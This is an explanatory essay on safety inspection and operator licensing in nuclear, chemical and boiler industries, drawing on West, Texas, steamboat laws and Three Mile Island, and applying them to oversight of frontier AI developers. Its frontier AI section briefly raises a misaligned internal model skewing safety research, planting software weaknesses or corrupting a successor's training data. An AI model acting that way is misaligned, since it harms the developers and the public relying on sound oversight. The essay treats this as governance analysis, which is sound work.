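# Inspection and staff licensing in nuclear, chemical and similar industries, and what they would mean for frontier AI

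## What inspectors and staff licences are meant to do

Governments use safety inspection and operator licensing to oversee industries where an accident could kill people outside the plant. Inspectors examine a site, its records and its staff. They have a right of entry and do not work for the organisation that runs the site. An operator licence is government permission for a named person to work the controls of a facility, or to direct those who do. Nuclear power stations are commonly subject to both. Chemical works are usually inspected, but the employer decides who is fit to run the plant. Since 2023 people have asked whether either tool would suit the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear field for lessons.

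### What outsiders cannot know

A plant's operator knows far more about its condition than outsiders do. Its staff know which alarms they routinely ignore and which repairs have been delayed for months. People living nearby bear much of the risk but know almost none of this.

A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, is a fairly pure case. It held between 40 and 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can detonate in a fire. On 17 April 2013 the ammonium nitrate detonated, about twenty minutes after the first report of a fire. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, according to the *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents. Hospitals treated more than 260 people. The explosion damaged over 150 buildings outside the site, and a nursing home with 145 beds stood 500 feet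 away.

One answer to this problem is to let injured people sue, which gives firms a reason to prevent harm. The legal economist Shavell (1983) explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that this threat is weaker if victims might never sue or if the firm could not pay. West closely fits the second condition. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* put the insurance losses at around $230 million, against a policy of $1 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy.

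Regulation alone also falls short in Shavell's model, because the regulator knows too little about the risk. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) listed four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost. Inspection is meant to give the regulator the missing knowledge, but somebody has to pay for it every year, whether or not anything goes wrong.

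Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a plant is safe, because disasters are rare even at badly run plants. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a worse-run one has a 1-in-100 chance. The first has about a 97% chance of going thirty years without a disaster and the second about 74%, so that record is only about 1.3 times as likely at the better plant. Anyone who wants to judge a plant's safety sooner has to look for the problems that come before an accident, such as corroded pipes, skipped tests and understaffed night shifts.

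### Four things a government can license

Licences and inspections differ in timing. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a set of principles from an organisation of mostly wealthy states, treats licences and permits as checks made before operations start, and supervision as work that continues afterwards. In practice the two often overlap, because a licence can set conditions that inspectors check.

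What the licence covers matters as much. A government can license a site. An English pub, for example, needs a licence for its premises, with conditions such as the hours for selling alcohol, and a landlord who moves down the road has to apply again. A nuclear site licence similarly permits an organisation to run a particular facility under certain conditions.

A regulator can also license a design or product. In the United States, a device with a radio transmitter, such as a mobile phone, needs a certificate from a body that the communications regulator has approved, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). The approved bodies check samples from suppliers or shops, rather than every phone, to see whether the phones on sale still conform.

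A licence can belong to an organisation, like a bank's, which covers the firm wherever it opens a branch, or to a person, like a driving licence, which stays valid when the driver changes cars.

Meeting the requirements for one of these permissions does not guarantee meeting those for another. A licensed driver can be in a car with no brakes, and a soundly run bank can occupy a building with no fire exit. So a proposal to "license AI" means little until its author specifies which of the four objects the licence would cover.

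### Inspection, audit, testing and self-reporting

Four other activities are easy to confuse: testing, auditing, inspection and self-reporting. A relief valve, which lets pressure out of a tank before the tank bursts, can illustrate the differences. To test the valve, a technician raises the pressure by a set procedure and notes when it opens. An auditor works mainly from records and statements, checking whether someone carried out the monthly test, whether that person's training was up to date, and whether anyone followed up on past failures. An inspector goes to the tank and may discover that someone has painted the valve shut. In self-reporting, the operator provides its own written account of the valve.

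The international definitions that Carnahan and Phelps reproduce are close to this, except that they allow a company's own employees to carry out an "inspection". That is a serious gap in the protection of outsiders, so the definition here includes independence and the right of entry. Under the international definitions, inspectors can use professional judgement where the requirements are general. This makes an inspection more subjective than a test, but it also allows an inspector to object to something that no rule-writer thought of.

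The methods overlap, since a good inspector also reads the logs and may ask for a test, but each misses some kinds of problem. Carnahan and Phelps note that an inspection generally establishes only the condition of the items examined, or of the batch they came from. An audit can cover a whole management system in a week, but a plant with perfect paperwork will pass even if a valve has been painted over.

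### From a standard to a consequence

Inspection makes a plant safer only as part of a chain: a standard to inspect against, a right of entry, a competent inspector, a finding (a failure that the inspector records and grades by its importance to safety) and a consequence. At West, several of these links were weak at once.

The standard was part of the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings* record that federal workplace rules allowed ammonium nitrate to be stored in wooden bins and required sprinklers only at sites holding more than 2,500 tons. An inspector who visited the week before the explosion could have seen a plywood bin of the material and found no violation on either point. Carnahan and Phelps give an everyday example: a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not make the pot electrically safe, however careful the inspector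 is.

No inspector visited the depot that week. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency with the power to enter, had last inspected it in 1985, 28 years earlier. A right of entry protects people only if officials use it. Without that right, officials need an invitation, and the operator chooses the day, the route and who answers questions.

Offshore oil better illustrates why inspectors need to be competent. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the US Interior Department set up a board to review its own oversight. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Panel urges tougher offshore regulation*, the board counted 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 platforms off the West Coast. Offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulator's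 staff had shrunk by a third, and the remaining inspectors were poorly trained. Such inspectors can check basic safety equipment, but they are unlikely to win an argument with a drilling engineer about the design of a well.

The same inspectors came under constant pressure from operators not to cite them for violations, which undermines the next step, reporting. If an inspector notices a fault but leaves it out of the report, the regulator does not learn of it. Grading faults by severity matters too, because any large plant will have many. If a missing signature and a cracked pressure vessel count the same, managers can clear most of their list by fixing the signatures, and the regulator cannot tell which plants have serious faults.

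When inspectors find a violation, someone has to act on it. The OECD's principles list warnings, improvement notices, fines and prosecutions, and ask officials to match the response to the seriousness of the violation. Snow reported in *Salazar's offshore safety board presents recommendations* that the offshore board recommended stronger penalties. West had a sort of private inspection that failed at this step. An insurer's survey recorded exposed 440-volt wiring at the depot in 2007 and a damaged electrical cord in 2008, though these faults may have had nothing to do with the fire. Two years later the company's insurer dropped it for failing to address safety concerns from such surveys. Losing cover is a real penalty, but an insurer cannot close a site, and the depot was still trading in 2013.

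Even with a complete chain, inspectors affect safety only indirectly. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* gives the example of food inspectors, who neither cook the food nor eat it and can only try to influence the people who do. This indirectness makes the effect of inspection hard to measure, and it is the main reason to take an interest in the people at the controls.

### Why examine people as well as plant

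Inspectors visit a control room for only a few hours, so they are unlikely to see how its operators handle an emergency, when there may be only minutes to choose what to do. Safety depends on those decisions as well as on sound equipment. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water.

An operator can run a plant competently for ten years without meeting a rare fault that would expose a gap in their understanding, so a good work record is weak evidence of how they would handle one. An examiner can present such a fault on paper or in a simulator.

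Britain usually leaves it to employers, rather than the state, to judge who is a "suitably qualified and experienced person" for a safety-related task. There are good reasons for this. An employer knows the plant and the candidate better, can watch someone work for months, and can test them on the actual equipment. A state examination costs money, tends to end up testing whatever is easy to mark, and may go out of date when the plant changes.

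An employer's certificate is nonetheless a declaration by an interested party. It doesn't show whether the test was hard enough, whether another company would have passed the same candidate, or whether the firm would have withheld the certificate when it was short of staff. Outsiders also can't easily find out how many people failed. For products, Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration is generally used where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with one. An explosion can do serious harm that a recall cannot undo. Inspectors can partly address these problems by checking how the employer trains and tests its staff, which is cheaper than examining each person and still lets the employer decide who is qualified.

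A personal licence also gives an operator some footing for refusing a bad order, which an employer's certificate cannot. The employer did not grant the licence and usually cannot take it away, and the holder has a personal reason to fear losing it. It is less clear how much difference this makes on a night shift when a manager is on the phone giving the order.

### Frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. A frontier developer is a company that makes them. Developers train a model by using computers in large data centres to adjust the billions of numbers that define it, called weights. Over weeks or months, these adjustments make the model good at predicting text, and then at performing useful tasks. The weights can be stored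 in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to remove its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely.

A model given a goal and tools can work as an agent, writing and running code, reading the results and continuing through many steps with little human direction. Release is the moment when a developer lets customers or the public use a model. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own models, often before release, in its research and operations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, safety research, engineering, training data production and maintenance of core computer systems among the uses. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor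 and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

Release is the only one of these activities that happens in public. Once a model is out, users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that training, the protection of the weights and the work of internal agents produce no such signals. Outsiders learn mostly what the company decides to tell them about these activities, which may well be riskier than release. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may allow internal systems to change code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues worry that a compromised or misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt its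 successor's training data.

Internal deployment resembles the fertiliser depot in who knows about the danger and who bears the harm, though nobody has a casualty count for it comparable to the one from West. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to have deep access to non-public information, which would give their "audit" nearly the reach of an inspection. But auditors who enter under a contract have no right of entry of their own. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who let assessors in can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish. The embedded assessors who began work inside some AI companies in 2026 also depend on the company's agreement.

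All four objects of licensing have a rough counterpart in frontier AI: the data centre, the model, the developer and the staff who train or supervise the systems. The model is the hardest to fit into this scheme because it can change so often. Kwon and Casper observe that a developer can keep retraining an internal system, connecting it to others and widening its permissions, without the fixed versions that customers demand of a product. The version an official examines may therefore no longer exist a month later, whereas an inspector can return to the same relief valve the next year.

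## 1833 to 1979: from boiler inspection to Three Mile Island

Britain had a law on factory inspection for three decades before it had proper inspectors. Under an act of 1802, county magistrates were supposed to appoint two "visitors" each year, who could enter cotton mills at any time. The *Factories Act 1833* followed a campaign against long hours for children. In the preamble to its inspection clause, Parliament admitted that the earlier system had failed. Mill owners had evaded the law, partly because nobody was specifically responsible for enforcing it.

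Parliament therefore created four inspectors for the whole country. They could enter any textile mill by day or night while it was running, question people under oath, copy the registers, make binding rules and hear cases. Their assistants could enter the schoolroom and the counting-house, but not the parts of the mill used for manufacturing, where the children worked. The law dealt with working hours and schooling but set no standard for the mill's boiler.

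### Steamboats

Governments first took up boiler safety on American rivers. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry as part of their tests. They disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

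In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and by July Congress had passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. The inspector gave an opinion on whether the boiler was sound, but Congress prescribed no test and no maximum pressure, and the strength of a riveted iron shell is hard to judge by eye. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent.

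The 1838 act also required "experienced and skilful engineers", meaning the men who ran the boilers and engines, but nobody examined them. Some had served an apprenticeship of only three months. Congress relied mostly on the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years for manslaughter, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

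In August 1852 the U.S. Congress filled most of these gaps. The government now paid the inspectors, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards. Each year the inspectors filled every boiler with water and pumped it to a set pressure. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size, rated to work at 110 pounds per square inch, had to withstand 165. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler tested with it leaks or tears instead of exploding. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with the maker's name and the quality of the iron, and inspectors could require one safety valve to be out of the crew's reach. If a board refused a certificate, the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector but could not try a different board until he had fixed the faults.

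The same boards examined engineers and pilots. They looked into an engineer's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and if satisfied licensed him for one year. They could revoke the licence for negligence or lack of skill. Anyone who worked as an engineer without a licence, or employed someone who did, forfeited $100. Congress also used licensing to aid inspection. Engineers and pilots had to point out defects to the inspectors, and lost their licences if they did not. Anyone who weighed down a safety valve to get more pressure faced a fine and up to 18 months in prison, "whether acting under orders or not".

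Boiler explosion rates on the western rivers give some indication of how much good this did. Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. The figures below are averages of those rates over longer periods, restated per billion miles.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
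| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1846 | 10 | 74 |
| 1847–1852 | 9 | 107 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no significant effect on the explosion rate but the 1852 law had a large one, after allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. They estimated that without the 1852 law the rate would have been more than four times as high in 1853, though less than twice as high by 1860. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the 1838 law with halving explosions, but the rate was already falling steeply before then, and so large an effect is hard to believe because the law included no test.

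Boiler equipment also improved at about the same time. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the metal overheated. Shortly before 1852, many owners fitted a separately driven pump, known as the "doctor", which kept the water level up. Better water gauges and stronger boiler ends came in around then too. With only eight years of data after the law, these causes are difficult to separate fully. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the water-pressure test, but they could not measure what licensing the engineers added, because Congress introduced both together.

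Sources also differ on the death toll. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives more than 700 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight months before the act, while The Waterways Journal gives a similar total for steamboat disasters from 1847 to 1852. The eight-month figure looks too high, because the rates above imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

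### Acid gas and coal mines

In Britain the next advance was a standard that an inspector could measure. Factories making alkali, a raw material for glass, gave off hydrochloric acid gas that killed trees and crops for miles. Landowners complained, and in 1862 a House of Lords committee chaired by one of them, Lord Derby, took evidence. William Gossage, a manufacturer, told the committee about a tower he had invented in 1836 that could condense nearly all the gas, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. The Alkali Act of 1863 required works to condense 95% of the gas, a figure agreed with the trade in advance.

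*The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862–1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes how inspectors eventually limited the acid gas in this Lancashire town. But many manufacturers poured the condensed acid into the local brook, where it reacted with heaps of alkali waste to make hydrogen sulphide. People could smell it up to eight miles from the stream. The 95% limit covered only what went up the chimney, so a firm could comply with it and still pollute the town.

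St Helens also had an early resident inspector. Resident inspectors work for the regulator but are based permanently at the site they inspect, or in this case in the town. The district inspector lived in Liverpool, and councillors complained that firms released gases at night when he was away. After 1881 the government stationed an inspector in St Helens. The chief inspector, Angus Smith, objected that the council wanted someone to lie in wait for offenders, whereas he thought the job was to spread good working methods. By 1885 the town's medical officer was reporting that the only acid escapes were accidental. The government moved the inspector to Chester in about 1887, over the council's protests.

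The government had inspected coal mines since 1850, but explosions continued, and one at the Oaks Colliery in 1866 killed about 360 men. An act of 1872 required mines to have a manager with a government certificate. Experienced managers could get one for past service, and newcomers had to pass an examination. Hansard's *Colliery Managers Question* records that the Home Secretary had received 3,596 applications by February 1873.

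It was not obvious who should hold the certificate. Large collieries often had an engineer who planned the workings, sometimes for several pits at once, and an "underviewer" who ran the pit from day to day. According to Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), officials at first gave certificates to men in sole charge of tiny pits but refused them to more competent underviewers at big ones. Some owners put forward men who could not read or write. The Home Office relented and allowed underviewers to hold certificates, and the *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* created two classes, for managers and under-managers, normally requiring five years' practical experience in a mine.

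The death rate fell over this period, from one death a year per 245 people employed in the 1850s to one per 430 in 1871–1875. This suggests that inspection may have helped, but it is weak evidence that certificates did, because the rate was already falling before 1872. Part of the later improvement also comes from a change in the official figures that Boyd reprints. From 1873 they included ironstone, fireclay and shale mines, and the number of people employed rose by more than a fifth in one year.

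### Boilers on land

Neither Congress nor Parliament set up regular inspection of boilers in ordinary factories. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, asks why Britain did not set up state inspection despite so many deaths and inquiries. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, contrasts France's official boiler standards with Britain's reliance on industrialists to regulate themselves.

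Insurers filled some of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it covered. An insurer has a reason to find a cracked plate, because it pays if the plate gives way. A tally in Hartford's journal, *The Locomotive*, in January 1890 listed 8,746 defects, 681 of them graded as dangerous. They included overloaded safety valves and boilers with no pressure gauge.

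But many owners bought no insurance, and boilers kept exploding. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880. By 1897 there was about one explosion a day. The country had many more boilers by then, so these totals do not show whether the average boiler had become safer.

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing down the four-storey building. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. According to the New England Historical Society, inspectors had examined the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month earlier. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) quotes a manager at Hartford, which sold inspections, who blamed a defect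 that was "impossible to discover". He had an interest in that conclusion, but if he was right, more inspections would not have helped and the remedy had to be a better-built boiler.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", and a Board of Boiler Rules drafted the technical requirements. The first set filled three pages. It limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Other states began writing their own rules, and manufacturers risked having to build a different boiler for each state. In 1915 ASME published a common code, dated 1914 and 114 pages long, that states could adopt as law. Inspectors and insurers could then check boilers everywhere against the same document.

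### Licences for reactors and their operators

Unlike most of these earlier measures, reactor operator licences did not follow a disaster. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to own reactors in the United States, and required a licence for each plant. Section 107 also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge, to set qualifications for the individuals who operated reactors, license them, and suspend the licences of those who broke the rules. A reactor thus needed permission for both the equipment and the people running it, as a passenger steamboat had since 1852. The commission later added a senior licence for people who direct operators.

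The commission was also supposed to promote nuclear power, which gave it a reason to go easy on the companies it regulated. In 1974, the year the commission began a trial of resident inspectors, Congress decided to split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975.

Britain began licensing reactor sites after a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire in October 1957 and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959 required a company to hold a site licence to run a reactor, and government inspectors could enforce the licence's conditions. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale, and let licence holders choose their own control-room staff.

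### What the crew saw at Three Mile Island

The American system faced its hardest test on 28 March 1979, when an accident occurred at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. A connected tank, the pressuriser, holds water with steam above it to absorb changes in pressure. The crew had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

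At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and within eight seconds the reactor had shut itself down. The core still gave off heat, as it does for days after a shutdown, and needed cooling. The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel went out. The crew took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it.

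Reactor water now poured out through the valve. After two minutes the pressure had dropped so far that emergency pumps started automatically, forcing water in at about 1,000 gallons a minute. The crew saw the level in the pressuriser climbing and believed the system had too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. So less than five minutes into the accident they turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from another to a trickle.

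In fact the leak was making the level rise. Water was rushing up through the pressuriser towards the open valve, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing more water after it. Pressure was falling while the level rose, which should have pointed to a leak. The pipe beyond the valve was also hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the crew were used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the urgent ones from the rest.

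By 5:41 a.m. the crew had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because of steam in the water. The top of the core was soon uncovered and began to overheat. At 6:22, after a supervisor from the next shift had arrived and looked at the readings, the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Years later, engineers using cameras found that about half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped, and investigators expected its effects on physical health to be negligible.

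### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident would have been a minor incident if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. It called the main causes "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as quoted by the American Institute of Physics. But it put much of the blame on those who had trained, instructed and examined the crew.

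The operators all held valid licences, and candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. Operators practised on a simulator run by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but the simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure. The crew therefore had to recognise within minutes a fault they had never practised.

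In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the leak in about 20 minutes, so the core survived. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo in early 1978 urging clearer instructions for operators. The company had still not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. Some NRC staff also knew of the problem, but the agency did not warn other plants.

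The Kemeny Commission harshly criticised the NRC for concentrating on large, sudden pipe breaks and neglecting smaller failures, which are more likely. Inspectors often relied on the company's records instead of making their own checks, and their manual was so long that many did not know exactly what they were supposed to do. The commission also found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power had survived the split of 1974. That attitude is one form of what critics call regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public.

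The commission wanted to keep operator licences and improve training and simulators, both of which the government and industry changed after 1979. It also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress did not do so. The commission argued that strict government standards would not be enough, because a plant can meet every requirement and still be unsafe. It said the industry should also set and police its own standards.

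## Since 1979: how reactor operators are trained, examined and licensed

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the United States kept individual licences for reactor operators but changed how people earn them. The NRC rewrote the rules, known as Part 55, in 1987. *Operators' Licenses*, on the government's eCFR website, gives the text in force in July 2026. The rules cover two jobs. A reactor operator may work the controls that directly affect the reactor's power, and a senior reactor operator may also direct other operators.

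### From the plant floor to the application

A typical candidate has spent a few years in a job that needs no licence, opening valves and checking pumps on the control room's instructions. Part 55 sets no minimum for schooling or experience, but the employer has to certify that the candidate has met the plant's own requirements, which normally include a high-school diploma and about three years of power-plant work. Some engineering graduates train directly for the senior licence.

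The class usually lasts about 18 months. Plants use what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. Trainers list the tasks that operators perform, work out what someone has to know or do for each one, and build lessons and tests around that. To detect a stuck relief valve, for example, a trainee would need to know that the level in the pressuriser can rise while the reactor is losing water. Trainers then revise the course based on how trained operators perform at work.

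Candidates must also perform at least five significant control operations that change the reactor's power or its reactivity (a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). They can do this at the real controls or on a simulator that copies their own plant's control room. A simulator used for this must model the plant's most recent fuel load, and the company must keep testing it and correct any differences from the real plant. Such a simulator is much better than the one the Three Mile Island crew practised on, but it still cannot show trainees a fault that nobody has programmed into it.

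A doctor examines each candidate and the company certifies the result. For some medical problems, the NRC grants a licence with conditions, such as wearing glasses on duty. After the medical, the company asks the NRC to test the candidate and must show that it needs another operator. So a candidate can't get the licence before finding an employer, whereas a lorry driver can.

### The written paper

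The examination follows the NRC's 2021 manual *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, usually called NUREG-1021. The requirements depend on which licence the candidate wants. The last column below covers operators whom the NRC excuses from repeating the basic paper.

| | Reactor operator | New senior operator | Operator moving up to senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 75 | 100, including 25 for seniors only | 25 |
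| Time allowed | 6 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Pass mark | 80% | 80% overall, and 70% on the senior questions | 80% |
| Walk-through tasks | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Simulator scenarios | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The basic paper draws questions from 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. Senior candidates also answer questions on fuel handling, the limits in the plant's licence and how to choose the right procedure for a given fault. Candidates used to sit a separate test of basic reactor physics and engineering, but those questions are now part of the plant's own paper. The NRC's slide presentation *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists this merger among the agency's steps to license operators more efficiently.

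All the questions are multiple choice, with four options each. The NRC does not round marks up, so a candidate for reactor operator needs 60 right answers out of 75 to pass. A candidate who knew 55 answers and guessed the other 20 would score 60 on average.

As in 1979, a candidate can do badly on emergency procedures and still pass the written paper on their average mark, because only the 25 senior questions have their own pass mark. But candidates must now pass the written paper and the practical tests separately, and the NRC has to rely on the practical tests to catch those who are weak on emergency procedures.

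Since 1999 companies have been able to write, supervise and mark the written exam themselves. The NRC must approve the questions beforehand and the marks afterwards, and it can take the job back. Companies may also draft the practical tests, but NRC examiners run them. Employers therefore play a much larger part than the phrase "state examination" suggests, which makes the rules on exam security more important. Those rules address a real risk, because in 1981 some of the operating staff at Three Mile Island copied answers in the NRC's own exams.

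### The walk-through and the simulator

In the walk-through, the examiner describes a starting situation and the candidate performs a task, explaining each step aloud. Most tasks take place in the control room or simulator. In the plant, candidates mostly mimic the steps, since they may not operate real equipment without the crew's permission. For some tasks, the usual method does not work and the candidate has to use an alternative from the procedures. Some tasks have a strict time limit. For the rest, candidates get at least twice the time the plant has found the task takes. They can look things up, as they could at work, but must know the first steps of an emergency procedure by heart.

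The simulator test comes closest to what operators faced in 1979. A small team operates a simulated plant in scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours each, while an instructor plays everyone outside the control room, including the plant's managers. A candidate's mistake counts against them even if a colleague corrects it. The examiner may also assume that a candidate who notices a colleague's mistake and does not correct it agreed with it.

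Examiners must decide in advance what counts as failing a critical task. The NRC manual gives the example of starting a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. A candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet that standard, so examiners also need to set a lower pressure at which the candidate fails if the pump is still off.

A hard-to-remove weakness of the simulator test is that everyone in it knows something is about to go wrong, whereas a real crew may have had months of quiet shifts before a fault. The test therefore shows only whether candidates can diagnose a fault when they are looking for one.

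Pass rates have generally been around 90%, but this is a poor guide to how hard the examination is, because employers send only people they have certified as ready and may already have dropped the weakest trainees. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, with an account of the extra training they have had. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after any later one. The NRC may excuse the candidate from repeating a part they passed.

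### Keeping a licence

A licence lasts six years and covers only the plant named on it. It also ends when the holder leaves the company, or when the company decides that the holder no longer needs it. This weakens one of the main arguments for personal licences, that they give operators some independence from their employer. A company cannot revoke an operator's licence for refusing an order, but it can move the operator to another job and let the licence lapse. Federal law bars nuclear employers from punishing people who raise safety concerns, but a worker who is punished has to bring a complaint and win it.

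Licence holders have to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. This is little more than a tenth of full-time hours, so managers and instructors can keep their licences active too. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before operating the controls again.

Retraining runs in continuous cycles of up to two years. As part of it, each operator has to pass a written examination and, every year, an operating test. eCFR lists what operators must practise unless the NRC has approved a programme based on the plant's own job analysis. They rehearse start-ups, shutdowns, leaks and power cuts every year, and rarer faults such as a stuck control rod every two years. For reactors of the Three Mile Island type, leak practice includes small leaks and the formation of steam in the cooling water, which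 misled the crew in 1979.

The company normally sets and marks these tests, but the NRC may run its own, with five walk-through tasks and two simulator scenarios of about an hour. Examiners then judge the whole crew as well as each member. If someone fails, the company takes them off licensed duties, and the NRC can ask for evidence of further training before they return.

Operators also have to stay fit for duty. They see a doctor every two years, may not drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area and may not use illegal drugs at all. Under a separate set of rules, Part 26, companies test staff at random for drugs and alcohol, doing at least half as many tests each year as there are staff covered. Part 26 also limits working hours, generally to 16 in any 24 and 72 in any seven days. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence if an operator refuses a test, lies on an application, deliberately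 breaks the rules or does anything it considers a hazard to the plant.

An NRC notice puts the paperwork under Part 55 at 171,299 hours a year across 94 respondents. That is about 1,800 hours each, or nearly one full-time job, not counting the time operators spend in class.

### The crew and the power to shut down

For a single operating reactor, the NRC requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. One senior operator has to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed person has to stay at the controls.

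The NRC added a third role after 1979, the shift technical advisor. The advisor has a degree or equivalent in engineering or science, knows how the plant behaves in accidents, and helps the crew work out what is happening. The advisor need not hold a licence and does not touch the controls. In 1985 the NRC let plants give this role to one of the senior operators on shift. This saves a salary, but in an emergency the person meant to work out what is happening may also be giving orders.

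An operator may shut the reactor down without a manager's permission. ANSI N18.7, an industry standard that the NRC endorsed, gives the person at the controls the authority and the responsibility to do so if they judge that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, or if a reading passes the limit for automatic shutdown and the automatic system fails to act. In an emergency, the crew may break a condition of the plant's licence with a senior operator's approval if nothing within the rules would protect the public.

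Using this authority to shut down a reactor is expensive, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells about $960,000 of electricity a day at $40 per megawatt-hour. A written duty to shut down at least gives operators a rule to cite when they do so, and means they have to justify hesitating.

Licensing and crew numbers do not guarantee that operators stay alert. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined the company $1.25 million and also fined individual operators.

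### What the industry checks for itself

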